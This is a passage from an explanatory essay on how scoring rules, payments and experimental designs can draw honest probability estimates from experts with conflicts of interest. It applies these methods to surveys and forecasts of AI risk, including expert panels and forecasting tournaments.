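Suppose Ana believes the probability is 10%, K is $1,000 and B is $10,000, so each percentage point she reports costs her $100. Reporting zero instead of 10% saves her $1,000 on her shares and costs her $10 in expected accuracy payments. The organisers would have to raise K enormously to change what she reports.

| K | Formula's reduction, in percentage points | Ana's best report |
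|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 500 | 0% |
| $50,000 | 10 | 0% |
| $100,000 | 5 | 5% |
| $500,000 | 1 | 9% |

With K at $500,000, Ana would receive about $496,000 if no attack happened, and a panel of nine people like her would cost almost $4.5 million for one question. The organisers could first charge each expert a fixed fee of $495,000, which wouldn't change the best report. But Ana would then owe more than $400,000 if the attack happened, and few people would agree to that. Asking 50 questions and paying for one chosen at random doesn't help either, because it divides the expected penalty on each question by 50.

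A larger panel weakens each member's incentive to shade the estimate, because one report moves the average less. With ten times as many experts, B would fall to $1,000 and K could fall to $50,000, but the total bill would stay the same. A larger panel helps only when the expert's stake depends on the published average. If Ana's manager reads her individual answer, adding experts doesn't weaken her incentive.

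### A tenfold error for eight cents

The quadratic rule is especially weak for rare events. Someone who believes 1% and reports 0.1% loses K × 0.009² in expectation, or about eight cents when K is $1,000. Yet for an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, the false report cuts a risk model's estimate of expected damage from $10 million to $1 million. The rule's penalty depends on the difference between the two probabilities, but the model multiplies probability by damage, so the error in its estimate depends on their ratio.

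The logarithmic rule is stricter. The expert pays K times the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The same misreport then costs about $14, which is still little beside a stake of thousands. With K at $1,000 and B at $10,000, Ana's best report under this rule would be 0.9% instead of zero, and if she believed 1% it would be 0.09%. She would never report zero, because the penalty would be infinite if the attack then happened. Nobody can collect an infinite penalty, so in practice the organisers would have to set a lowest permitted report or cap the loss.

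### Paying back a known stake

The organisers could cancel the stake instead of outbidding it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if she rents it. If the mayor knows that the kickback is worth $200, she can pay him using an ordinary proper scoring rule and deduct $200 whenever she rents the hall. He then gains nothing by steering her towards it. Boutilier proves that every proper payment rule in this setting is a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision.

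For Ana, the organisers would add $100 to her payment for each percentage point she reports. An honest answer of 10% would cost them an extra $1,000, far less than a K of $500,000. But they would have to know her stake almost exactly. If K is $1,000 and her stake is $10,000, estimating the stake at $9,000 leaves $1,000 of it in place. That is enough to lower her report by 50 points, so she still says zero. If they estimate it at $11,000, she says 60%. To keep her report within one point of her honest answer, they would have to know her stake to within $20.

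Boutilier is more optimistic about how much misreporting harms the decision. If an expert's stake is roughly known, there is a limit to how much she can gain by misreporting, and steeper penalties for error limit how far her report will stray from what she believes. She is also most tempted to misreport near the point where the decision maker would switch from one choice to the other, and a wrong choice there does the decision maker little harm.

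However, the method works less well for experts with stronger conflicts of interest. Those whose interests directly oppose the decision maker's require the most compensation and may refuse to take part without it. Boutilier therefore suggests choosing experts whose interests match the decision maker's or are small compared with hers, or experts she can require to answer. A regulator also can't easily put a price on an engineer's friendships or a campaigner's reputation.

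A regulator can also keep the threshold for a decision secret, so that experts don't know which answer would get the decision they want. Boutilier finds that this reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it, because an expert can still guess where the threshold is. Ana wouldn't need to guess, because every point she takes off her estimate helps her shares.

### Hedging against the event

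An expert can also have a stake in whether the attack happens, regardless of what she reports. Ana's shares, for example, might lose value if it did. This wouldn't affect her report if she cared only about her average income. But most people are risk-averse, meaning that an extra dollar is worth more to them when they are poorer. Ana therefore has a reason to use her report as a kind of insurance, overstating the chance of an attack so that her accuracy payment is larger if her shares collapse.

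Kadane and Winkler analysed this problem in 1988 in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld reprinted in 1999. They examined three ways of eliciting probabilities, including scoring rules, and found that all three can fail when a risk-averse expert has a stake in the event. The direction of the error depends on the stake. If the accuracy payment is small compared with the expert's wealth, her best report under the quadratic rule satisfies

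q/(1 − q) = m × p/(1 − p),

where *m* is the value to her of an extra dollar if the attack happens, divided by its value if it doesn't. Suppose the attack would cost Ana half her wealth and so make each dollar worth twice as much to her. She believes 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and reports odds of 2 to 9, or 18%. A seller of security software who would be twice as rich after an attack has an *m* of one half, and reports 5%. Ana's shares therefore push her report up through this route, and down if a high published estimate would lower their price.

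Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested these effects on 301 people in Burkina Faso, most of them students. Participants estimated the probability of events such as two dice adding up to a given number, and earned up to about $9 under a quadratic scoring rule. Some also received a bonus of about $4 or $18 if the event happened. As the theory predicts, the bonus lowered the probabilities they reported, and the larger bonus lowered them more. The effect was smaller than predicted and appeared mainly for likely events, with no obvious effect for the least likely ones. Other participants, who could bet on the events, tended to bet heavily on likely ones while reporting lower probabilities for them, which insured them against losing the bet.

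Raising the payments for accuracy didn't help. When Armantier and Treich multiplied the payments by ten, making the top prize slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary, participants who had no bonus moved their reports further towards 50%. With more money at risk, they apparently cared more about receiving a similar sum whatever the dice showed. Participants who earned a flat fee gave less biased but more erratic answers.

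Paying in lottery tickets is the standard remedy for this kind of caution. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, calculate that a moderately risk-averse person who believes an event has a 30% chance would report 34% if paid in cash. They instead use the quadratic rule to award points, each worth a 1% chance of winning $50. Someone who reports a 30% chance of drawing a red ball gets 51 points if the ball is red and 91 if it is white. Since she can win only $50 or nothing, she does best by maximising her chance of winning, which means reporting honestly. In their experiment, the lottery shifted reports in the direction the researchers expected, although many economists had concluded from earlier work that such lotteries fail in practice.

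Armantier and Treich point out that paying for accuracy in lottery tickets removes the effect of an outside stake only if the stake is also paid in tickets. An experimenter can pay a bonus for a dice roll in tickets, but no regulator can do the same with an expert's shares in an AI company. Armantier and Treich also cite a proof by Karni and Safra that a broad class of methods can't recover unbiased beliefs when the experimenter doesn't know the expert's stakes.

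### When the forecast changes what happens

Scoring also requires an outcome to compare with the forecast. Suppose a regulator asks how likely a new AI system is to cause a serious attack if the company releases it, and will block the release if the answer is above 5%. A safety researcher who believes 3% but wants the system blocked can say 50%. The system is then never released, so the scoring rule can't penalise her, even if the system was safe. An employee who believes 10% can say 1% to get the system released, but he can be penalised if it then causes an attack.

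The same problem can make experts lie even when they care only about their scores. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. The company pays experts only for improving the forecast of the option it chooses. If she is honest, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved that forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but falsely says that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar and she can expect a reward. The company then makes the worse investment because it paid for accuracy. Othman and Sandholm first noticed this problem in 2010.

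Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can guarantee honest forecasts only by leaving every option some chance of being chosen, including options that look bad. A company might accept that for a small investment, but a regulator would have to release some apparently dangerous AI systems at random. If it released them only 1% of the time, it would also have to make the accuracy payments in those cases 100 times larger to keep the same expected penalty for inaccuracy.

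A less drastic repair, proposed in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), is to have two or more experts compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. A single expert may steer the decision maker towards an option with a predictable outcome, because predictable outcomes are easier to score well on. Competition removes this advantage, because the rival can predict the outcome just as easily. But the proof assumes that the experts want only to beat each other, and two employees of one company may both want a release more than they want to win. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists another repair, which is to score experts against a proxy. For example, an AI regulator could score them on the results of a hacking test that takes place whether or not the company releases the system. However, an expert could forecast the test honestly and still misreport how much harm criminals would do.

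A forecast can also directly change the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recalls that McCarthy assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the outcome. That assumption fails if a public warning about attacks on hospitals leads them to improve their defences.

In a hypothetical case, the chance of an attack is 40% if the expert reports zero, and falls by half a percentage point for every point she reports. A report of about 27% would be accurate once published, because it would bring the chance down to about 27%. Under the quadratic rule, however, she maximizes her expected score by reporting 32.5%, which lowers the chance to about 24%. She exaggerates because frightened hospitals make an attack less likely, and so make the outcome easier to predict. Chan (2022), in *Scoring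 Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows more generally that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world in this way. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, find that for yes-or-no questions a specially designed rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to one that is accurate once published, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that no rule can do this for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

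### Questions that resolve too late or never

A payment in the distant future is worth less than the same sum today, while a stake may pay off at once. At an interest rate of 5%, $500,000 in 20 years is worth about $188,000 now, so the K that kept Ana within one point of her belief would let her shade her estimate by almost three points if it were paid then. K is effectively zero if nobody will ever know the answer, which could easily happen with questions about how much an AI system contributed to an attack.

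The problem is worse for forecasts of human extinction. Money would be worthless to Ana afterwards, so *m* in the hedging formula is zero, and her best report is zero however likely she thinks extinction is.

Reciprocal scoring pays experts for predicting what another group of forecasters will say, so the organisers can pay them as soon as both groups have answered. If each group expects the other to follow the evidence, its own honest estimate is a sensible prediction of the other's answer. Such a scheme rewards knowledge, since better-informed people can expect higher scores when predicting under a strictly proper rule, as *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) explains. That result assumes that everyone held the same beliefs before learning what they know, which is doubtful for AI researchers in opposing camps.

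The method also rewards any bias that the groups share. If two panels from Ana's company privately believe 10% but each expects the other to say 2%, both earn the most by saying 2%. A comparison panel with no stake would prevent this, but if a sufficiently well-informed one exists, the organisers could use its estimates instead.

In a Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they are rewarded for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The method assumes that holding an opinion is some evidence that others hold it too, so people should expect their own view to be more common than the group predicts. Suppose 40% of a panel say that a danger exceeds 5%, and the panel had predicted that 25% would. With the usual logarithmic formula, saying that the danger exceeds 5% scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and the opposite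 answer scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. If each point pays $1,000, the first answer earns about $690 more than the second, so an expert who would lose $1,000 by giving it still has a reason to lie. Honesty gives the best expected score only if the others are honest too, the group is large and its members share the same starting beliefs.

One advantage of prediction markets over a fixed panel is that outsiders can profit by correcting someone with a stake. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and its price serves as the forecast. If Ana's company pushed the price from ten cents down to two, anyone who believed the event had a 10% chance could buy a contract worth ten cents for two. The company would have to keep selling at a loss to hold the price down.

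This works if enough informed traders have the money to bet against the company and expect to be paid. A contract that costs five cents and should be worth ten returns only about 3.5% a year if it takes 20 years to settle, so a trader who can earn 5% elsewhere would not buy it, and the price would stay wrong. Traders can also mislead each other. In one common type of market, each trader earns money for improving on the previous forecast, and Chen and colleagues note that a trader can profit by posting a false forecast first and making a large correction later.

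### Payment and sincere beliefs

All these schemes try to bring the report into line with the belief. They can't help Ben, who already reports the 2% he sincerely believes. For an expert whose belief *b* is itself distorted, the shading formula becomes

q = b − B/(2K).

As K grows, the report approaches *b*, so even an unlimited accuracy payment would leave Ben's report at 2%. Compensating him perfectly for his shares would also leave it at 2%.

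The prospect of payment might make Ben think harder about the evidence, but the students in the lawsuit experiment earned money for accuracy and still favoured their own side. He may not learn much from the outcome either. Even if 10% is right, there will probably be no attack. If there is none and K is $500,000, Ben would lose $200, while a colleague who had said 10% would lose $5,000.

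## What tests can separate the two kinds of bias?

An analyst who sees only Ben's estimate of 2% can tell that it suits his employer, but not whether his stake produced it. Ben may know something outsiders don't, or he may have anchored on last year's figure. To find the cause, a researcher has to change the stake, the information or the question and see whether the answers change too.

### Four explanations for one estimate

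Ben's stake may have shifted what he believes or what he reports. But he may also have private information, such as the results of internal safety tests. He may have given the danger a lower probability before he saw the evidence (a lower prior). Or he may have taken the job because he already thought the danger was small, in which case his belief explains his stake. Several causes would produce the same data, which economists call an identification problem. Surveying 10,000 employees instead of 100 would measure the gap between them and outsiders more precisely, but it wouldn't show why the gap exists.

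Assigning the motive at random can separate the two kinds of bias only if the assignment changes nothing else that affects people's answers, a condition called excludability. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two popular types of experiment often break this condition. In one, people read about identical methods that lead to either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, much like the gun-control experiment, where people saw the same numbers under different headings. In the other, people read identical information endorsed by either their own party or the other one. For example, people who want gun bans to work usually also believe that they do, so an unwelcome result also surprises them.

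Prior beliefs alone can give someone good reason to rate the same method very differently depending on its result, even if they have no stake in the answer. In an invented example, Lena has no stake in a certain safeguard, but long experience has made her 80% sure that it works. She reads about a test of the safeguard and initially thinks the test is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound test gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one 50% of the time. A sound test would therefore find that the safeguard works with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, and a flawed one with probability 50%. If the test finds that the safeguard works, Lena's probability that the test is sound should rise to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50), or 60%. If it finds that the safeguard fails, the same calculation gives 34%.

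People's ratings of evidence can also be a poor guide to what they end up believing. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Bayesian or biased?* that women who drank a lot of coffee in Kunda's caffeine experiment criticised the research but still substantially raised their estimates of their own chance of getting the disease it described.

Tappin and colleagues measured people's prior beliefs and then gave them evidence of known strength. People judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true, and after each judgment they saw "true" or "false", which was correct two times in three. Somebody who gives a statement a 20% chance and then sees "true" should double the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, which is a 33% chance. If people update more, relative to this calculation, after welcome signals than after unwelcome ones, a difference in prior beliefs can't be the reason, because the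 calculation already includes them.

### Evidence that drives people apart

Two people who disagree more after reading the same evidence may both be reasoning correctly. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. A test shows high cholesterol. If that result points to one disease when blood sugar is low and to the other when it is high, doctors who make different assumptions about the patient's blood sugar should draw opposite conclusions.

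Jern and colleagues apply the same idea to the experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies. In their example, a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and also 80% sure that most experts disagree. She assumes that studies usually get the right answer when the expert consensus is right, but are equally likely to go either way when it is wrong, because researchers' biases then interfere. She therefore takes the conflicting studies as evidence that the consensus is wrong and that the death penalty deters crime. With the probabilities they chose, she should move from 80% to 88%, while an opponent with the opposite beliefs should move from 20% to 12%.

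They suggest a similar explanation for Plous's experiment on nuclear power. Supporters and opponents read about a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and both sides became surer of their views. People who expect breakdowns and trust the containment should find such a report reassuring, while people who think a safe plant wouldn't break down at all should find it alarming. AI experts could disagree about a near miss in the same way.

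Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule out that people in these experiments reasoned this way. They also ran an experiment with invented diseases, in which nobody had anything at stake. When two conflicting test results should have made people surer of their first diagnosis, 43% became surer, compared with 22% when the results should have made no difference. Many people still gave answers that didn't fit the theory.

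This defence is limited because standard Bayesian reasoning doesn't allow beliefs to drift in a direction the believer can predict, as the philosopher Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*. A person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, which is called the martingale property. If an engineer says 10% but expects to say 5% after a year at an AI company, she should already say 5%. Dorst thinks predictable drift can be rational, but only if one gives up some standard assumptions.

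### Eight tests and their predictions

No single test excludes every alternative, but motivational and cognitive biases predict different results in each of the following.

| Test | If the bias is motivational | If the bias is cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| Assign stakes at random | Estimates lean towards the assigned interest | All groups make similar errors |
| Reverse which answer is favourable | The error changes direction | The error keeps its direction |
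| Change the anchor or the question format | The lean towards the favourable answer remains | The estimate moves with the anchor or format |
| Change the payment for accuracy | A distorted report moves towards the belief, but a distorted belief may not move | Little changes, unless more effort helps |
| Compare private with public answers | A distorted report changes, but a distorted belief doesn't | The answers are the same |
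| Ask for ratings of evidence before its direction is known | Ratings of unwelcome evidence fall once people learn its direction | Any change is unrelated to the person's stake |
| Check the sign of errors on resolved questions | Errors favour each expert's interests | Errors follow the same pattern whatever the expert's interests |
| Follow the same people as their stakes change | Estimates change when the stake does | Estimates don't depend on the stake |

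Some of these predictions are not clear-cut. Changing the question format can also alter a motivational bias. The students who watched sports contests, for example, favoured their own side more when asked for predictions than when asked for probabilities. And once people learn the result, their ratings of the evidence can change because of a prior belief, which was Lena's reason.

One way to control for prior beliefs is to ask people beforehand what they would conclude from each possible result. Their prior beliefs affect both the hypothetical answer and the real one, so those beliefs alone shouldn't explain a difference between the two. Little and Nunnari's *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind by Lilley and Wheaton. People changed their beliefs less in response to real information than to the same information presented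 as hypothetical, particularly when it was unfavourable.

### Experts hired by one side

Researchers can randomly assign experts to a client, even though they can't randomly assign people to careers. In real trials, prosecutors and defence lawyers look for expert witnesses they expect to agree with them, so a disagreement between the experts shows little about the effect of being hired. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the psychologist Daniel Murrie avoided this problem. He recruited more than 100 practising forensic experts by offering free training in two standard methods of scoring the risk posed by sex offenders, then deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence.

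UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* reports that the prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores than the defence's. Experts using these standard scoring methods rarely differ by more than a few points, but most opposing pairs in the study differed by more than chance would explain. Not every expert was biased. The result is unusually relevant to AI risk because these professionals were judging a danger for a client and had a standard method to follow.

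The scores alone don't show whether the experts believed them. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that after Murrie and a colleague sent the participants their results, the participants still thought other people were the ones at risk of bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. This suggests that many were sincere, though experts who had knowingly slanted their scores might have said the same.

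Varying when people learn which side they must argue gives better evidence. The order in which unbiased people receive information shouldn't affect what they conclude once they have all of it. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned about 1,500 Americans to argue for or against real ballot proposals. Some learned their side before reading the facts about a proposal, and others afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people who argued for a proposal were 7.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than people who argued against it. Learning the side first widened this gap by another 4.7 points.

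A person who only wants to sound consistent with her own argument can do so no matter when she learns her side, so the extra 4.7 points probably come from how people read the facts, as in the Texas lawsuit experiment. But order can affect memory without any motive, and Little and Nunnari found no clear sign that people remembered more of the facts that helped their side.

A companion experiment replaced the arguing with endorsements from politicians. Support was about 12 points higher when the endorsements came from people's own party rather than the other one, but this effect was no larger when people saw the endorsements before the arguments than after. This fits the critique by Tappin and colleagues, since people may simply treat their party's advice as information.

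### Messages that carry no information

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) removes the influence of prior beliefs by giving people messages from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. For one question, people read that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and guessed the figure for 2016, at the end of his presidency. Thaler assumed that Republicans would prefer a high answer and Democrats a low one. Their guess had to be a median, a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low, and they earned more the closer it was to the truth.

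A computer then chose one of two sources at random to send a message that the answer was greater than the person's guess or that it was less. "True News" always sent true messages, and "Fake News" always sent false ones. People didn't know which source had sent the message and had to estimate the probability that it was True News. A quadratic scoring rule rewarded honest estimates with a better chance of a $10 bonus.

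Take someone who guesses 50. By her own account, there is a 50% chance that the true figure is higher. True News would then send "greater" with probability ½. Fake News would send "greater" whenever the figure is lower, which also has probability ½. If she thinks the two sources are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(True News | "greater") = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The same is true of the message "less." Her guess of 50 already reflects everything she knows or believes about crime, so neither private information nor an unusual prior belief gives her a reason to trust one message more than the other. A person who reacts too weakly to all evidence, or who neglects base rates, should also trust both messages equally, so these cognitive errors can't explain a difference in trust.

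Thaler represents a wish as an extra piece of evidence:

log odds of True News after the message = log odds before + φ × m.

Here *m* is how much more attractive it is to believe the message than to disbelieve it, and φ is how much such attractions influence the person's beliefs. An unbiased person has a φ of zero. The experiment measures only the product of *m* and φ, so it can't distinguish a strong attraction from a strong tendency to be influenced by it.

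In the main analysis, 897 people who preferred one party judged messages on nine political topics. On average, they thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be from True News than one that didn't. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics, and it was larger among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, people trusted messages less than those that suited their party but more than those that didn't. Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later.

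People also trusted the false political messages about 6 points more than the true ones. When a person's guess is too high, a message saying that the answer is even higher is false. If she guessed too high because she wanted the answer to be high, she will also find that message attractive.

There is good evidence that participants believed their answers and weren't just cheering for their party. Half of them guessed again after seeing the message, and they moved more readily in their party's direction. Thaler argues that a person who only wanted to make a political statement would already have made it in her first guess. A few may still have held something back the first time. Thaler also checked whether people had misreported their medians to make the second question easier. They didn't know about that question in the first round, but their first-round guesses were no more accurate than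 later ones.

The design has two weaknesses. Thaler couldn't assign people to parties at random, so he had to assume which answers each party's supporters wanted. The messages are also artificial, and as Little and Nunnari point out, most real information doesn't come with a known chance of being true. Researchers could still use the design with AI experts on any question whose answer the researchers know and the experts don't, such as the result of an unpublished safety test, but not on the chance of a catastrophe, because they need to know the answer to write the messages.

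### Two firms and two safeguards

A reversal test is easier to run on working experts, because it needs only people with opposite interests who answer the same questions. For example, staff at two AI companies and independent experts could estimate the probability that each company's safeguard will hold for a year.

| Who is judging | Firm A's safeguard | Firm B's safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's staff | 90% | 75% |
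| Firm B's staff | 75% | 90% |
| Independent experts | 80% | 80% |

The staff's four answers average 82.5%, so company employees are slightly more optimistic than the independents. General optimism raises a person's estimates for both safeguards. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes this effect, and would also remove the effect of a high anchor in the questionnaire. After the subtraction, each firm's staff still favour their own safeguard by 15 points.

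A real difference in quality would also cancel out when both firms' answers are averaged. If everyone thought A's safeguard was better by *d* points, and all staff favoured their own firm by *k* points, A's staff would rate their own safeguard *k* + *d* points higher than B's. B's staff would rate theirs *k* − *d* points higher than A's. The average of the two leads is *k*, which here is 15.

These 15 points are evidence of a motive only if everyone has the same information. Suppose all the staff start by giving any safeguard a 75% chance of holding, or odds of 3 to 1. Each firm then tests its own safeguard privately and gets a result that is three times as likely if the safeguard will hold as if it will fail. The odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. Staff at both firms now say 90% for their own safeguard and 75% for the other, as in the table, even though wishful thinking played no part in their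 estimates.

If outsiders' estimates are right on average, though, private information should raise some firms' estimates and lower others. Two firms could both have had good news, but private information would be a much less likely explanation if the staff of 20 firms all rated their own safeguard 15 points above the outsiders' figure. It could still explain the gap if outsiders had overlooked that firms keep only the safeguards that do well in testing.

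The researchers could also give all three groups the complete test records for both safeguards. If the gap then fell from 15 points to 3, most of it must have come from differences in information. If it stayed at 15, a motive would be more plausible but not certain, since A's staff may have joined because they already preferred its methods. Staff also think more about their own product, so attention alone could explain some of the gap, as in the World Cup study. The researchers could rule out sorting and prior beliefs by randomly assigning engineers who work for neither firm to advise one or the other.

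### Finding the report and the belief

Most of these tests measure the whole motivational error, *r* − *p*, but don't show how much of it is in the expert's belief and how much is in the report. This is true of random assignment, reversal, and one-sided misses on resolved questions. To separate the two parts, a researcher needs more than one answer from each expert.

A difference between an expert's public answer and a private one that can't affect any stake reveals a distorted report. Paying for accuracy can also reveal distortion, if the payment is large enough to outweigh the stake. Both tests can miss a distortion. Ana, who privately believes 10%, will keep saying 2% if she doubts that the survey is confidential, and her answers will look just like Ben's.

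A distorted belief is harder to find because nobody can observe what people who already have a stake would have concluded without it, so researchers have to compare groups. They can assign stakes at random and then ask for private, paid answers, as in the experiment with buyers' and sellers' advisers. They can also vary whether people learn their side before or after seeing the evidence, or use Thaler's messages. These methods give people little reason to lie, so any remaining bias is probably sincere.

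Following people over time can help with both. If Ana sells her shares, her public answer could jump from 2% to 10% the next day. Ben's would probably change slowly or not at all, since he would still remember the evidence one-sidedly. But employees may leave a company *because* they have come to think its systems are dangerous, and they may then be free to talk about tests they had to keep secret. Changes that employees don't choose, such as a share scheme that ends on a fixed date, would allow a fairer comparison.

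## What do AI risk estimates show when these tests are applied?

Estimates of AI risk differ a great deal between groups, but surveys usually compare people by job or field rather than by what they stand to gain, so the surveys can't show how much of the difference comes from the experts' stakes. The clearest errors in the data look cognitive, because worried and sceptical forecasters mostly erred in the same direction on questions with known answers.

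### Differences between employers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives average ratings for some of the statements. (AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
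|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

In the first row, safety researchers were the most worried and industry staff the least, as their careers would lead us to expect. But academics gave similar answers to industry staff, even though universities don't sell AI systems. Industry staff also disagreed most with the claim that safety work wastes time, which a simple commercial motive wouldn't explain.

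These averages come from very few people. Only seven safety researchers seem to have answered, since their average for every statement is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study, has a larger sample of 272 experts. The panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue. The paper lists the type of employer for 227 of the experts, of whom 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. Nine people are too few to show whether company staff give different estimates, and the number behind any one estimate may be smaller because experts rated the severity only of risks they knew well.

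*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison. It reports forecasts from 339 experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, including 76 in the AI industry and 119 in AI policy. Differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. This is some evidence against a large industry bias in forecasts of how fast AI will advance. It is much weaker evidence about bias in estimates of danger, because the questions mostly concerned AI's abilities, use and economic effects. Also, only 20 of the industry experts worked for any of five leading AI companies.

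The heads of those companies differ more from other experts. Murphy and colleagues contrast their panel with company leaders who predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, which most of the panel thought was too early. The leaders may have known more about unreleased systems, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Both the knowledge and the incentive would lead them to predict earlier dates than the panel.

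*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median estimate was 10%, and 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. Language models have biases of their own, so their agreement doesn't show what a human expert with no stake in the answer would conclude.

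### Who ends up in the sample

Self-selection can produce large differences between groups' estimates without anyone distorting an answer. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% for the chance that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked almost the same question before the event, gave a median answer in the 40% to 60% range.

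People who spend an evening hearing about AI risk are probably more worried than most. The surveys also differed in that the Harvard audience chose from fixed ranges and answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it shows how much a median can depend on who answers and when.

Murphy and colleagues could measure part of this problem because they knew whom they had invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI safety, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences barely changed the forecasts. However, weighting can't correct for people's reasons for joining a lab or a safety organisation.

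Knowledge is another possible explanation. Field found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field thinks this lack of familiarity affects how people judge the risk. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read safety research. Safety researchers knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so neither group knew more about both subjects.

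### Forecasts with known answers

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists in fields such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that have since resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI progress that happened.

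| What happened | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. A single misjudgment about the pace of progress could explain all four errors.

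The same tournament also covered climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups overestimated the growth of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and experts did so by more. In both fields, experts expected more technical progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Either enthusiasm for a field or constant attention to it could produce this pattern.

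If a wish to be proved right had inflated the forecasts of people who fear AI, they should have overestimated its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group well suited to this test. Three-quarters of its 421 forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Around the start of 2025, the group forecast results for the end of that year.

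| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

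The forecasters underestimated progress in hacking, the ability on the list most closely tied to misuse. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. Someone who wanted the danger to look large would be more likely to err in the other direction. Wishful thinking could more easily explain why the forecasters overestimated public concern, because many of them hoped others would share their worry. But people who think about AI every day may also forget how little most voters think about it.

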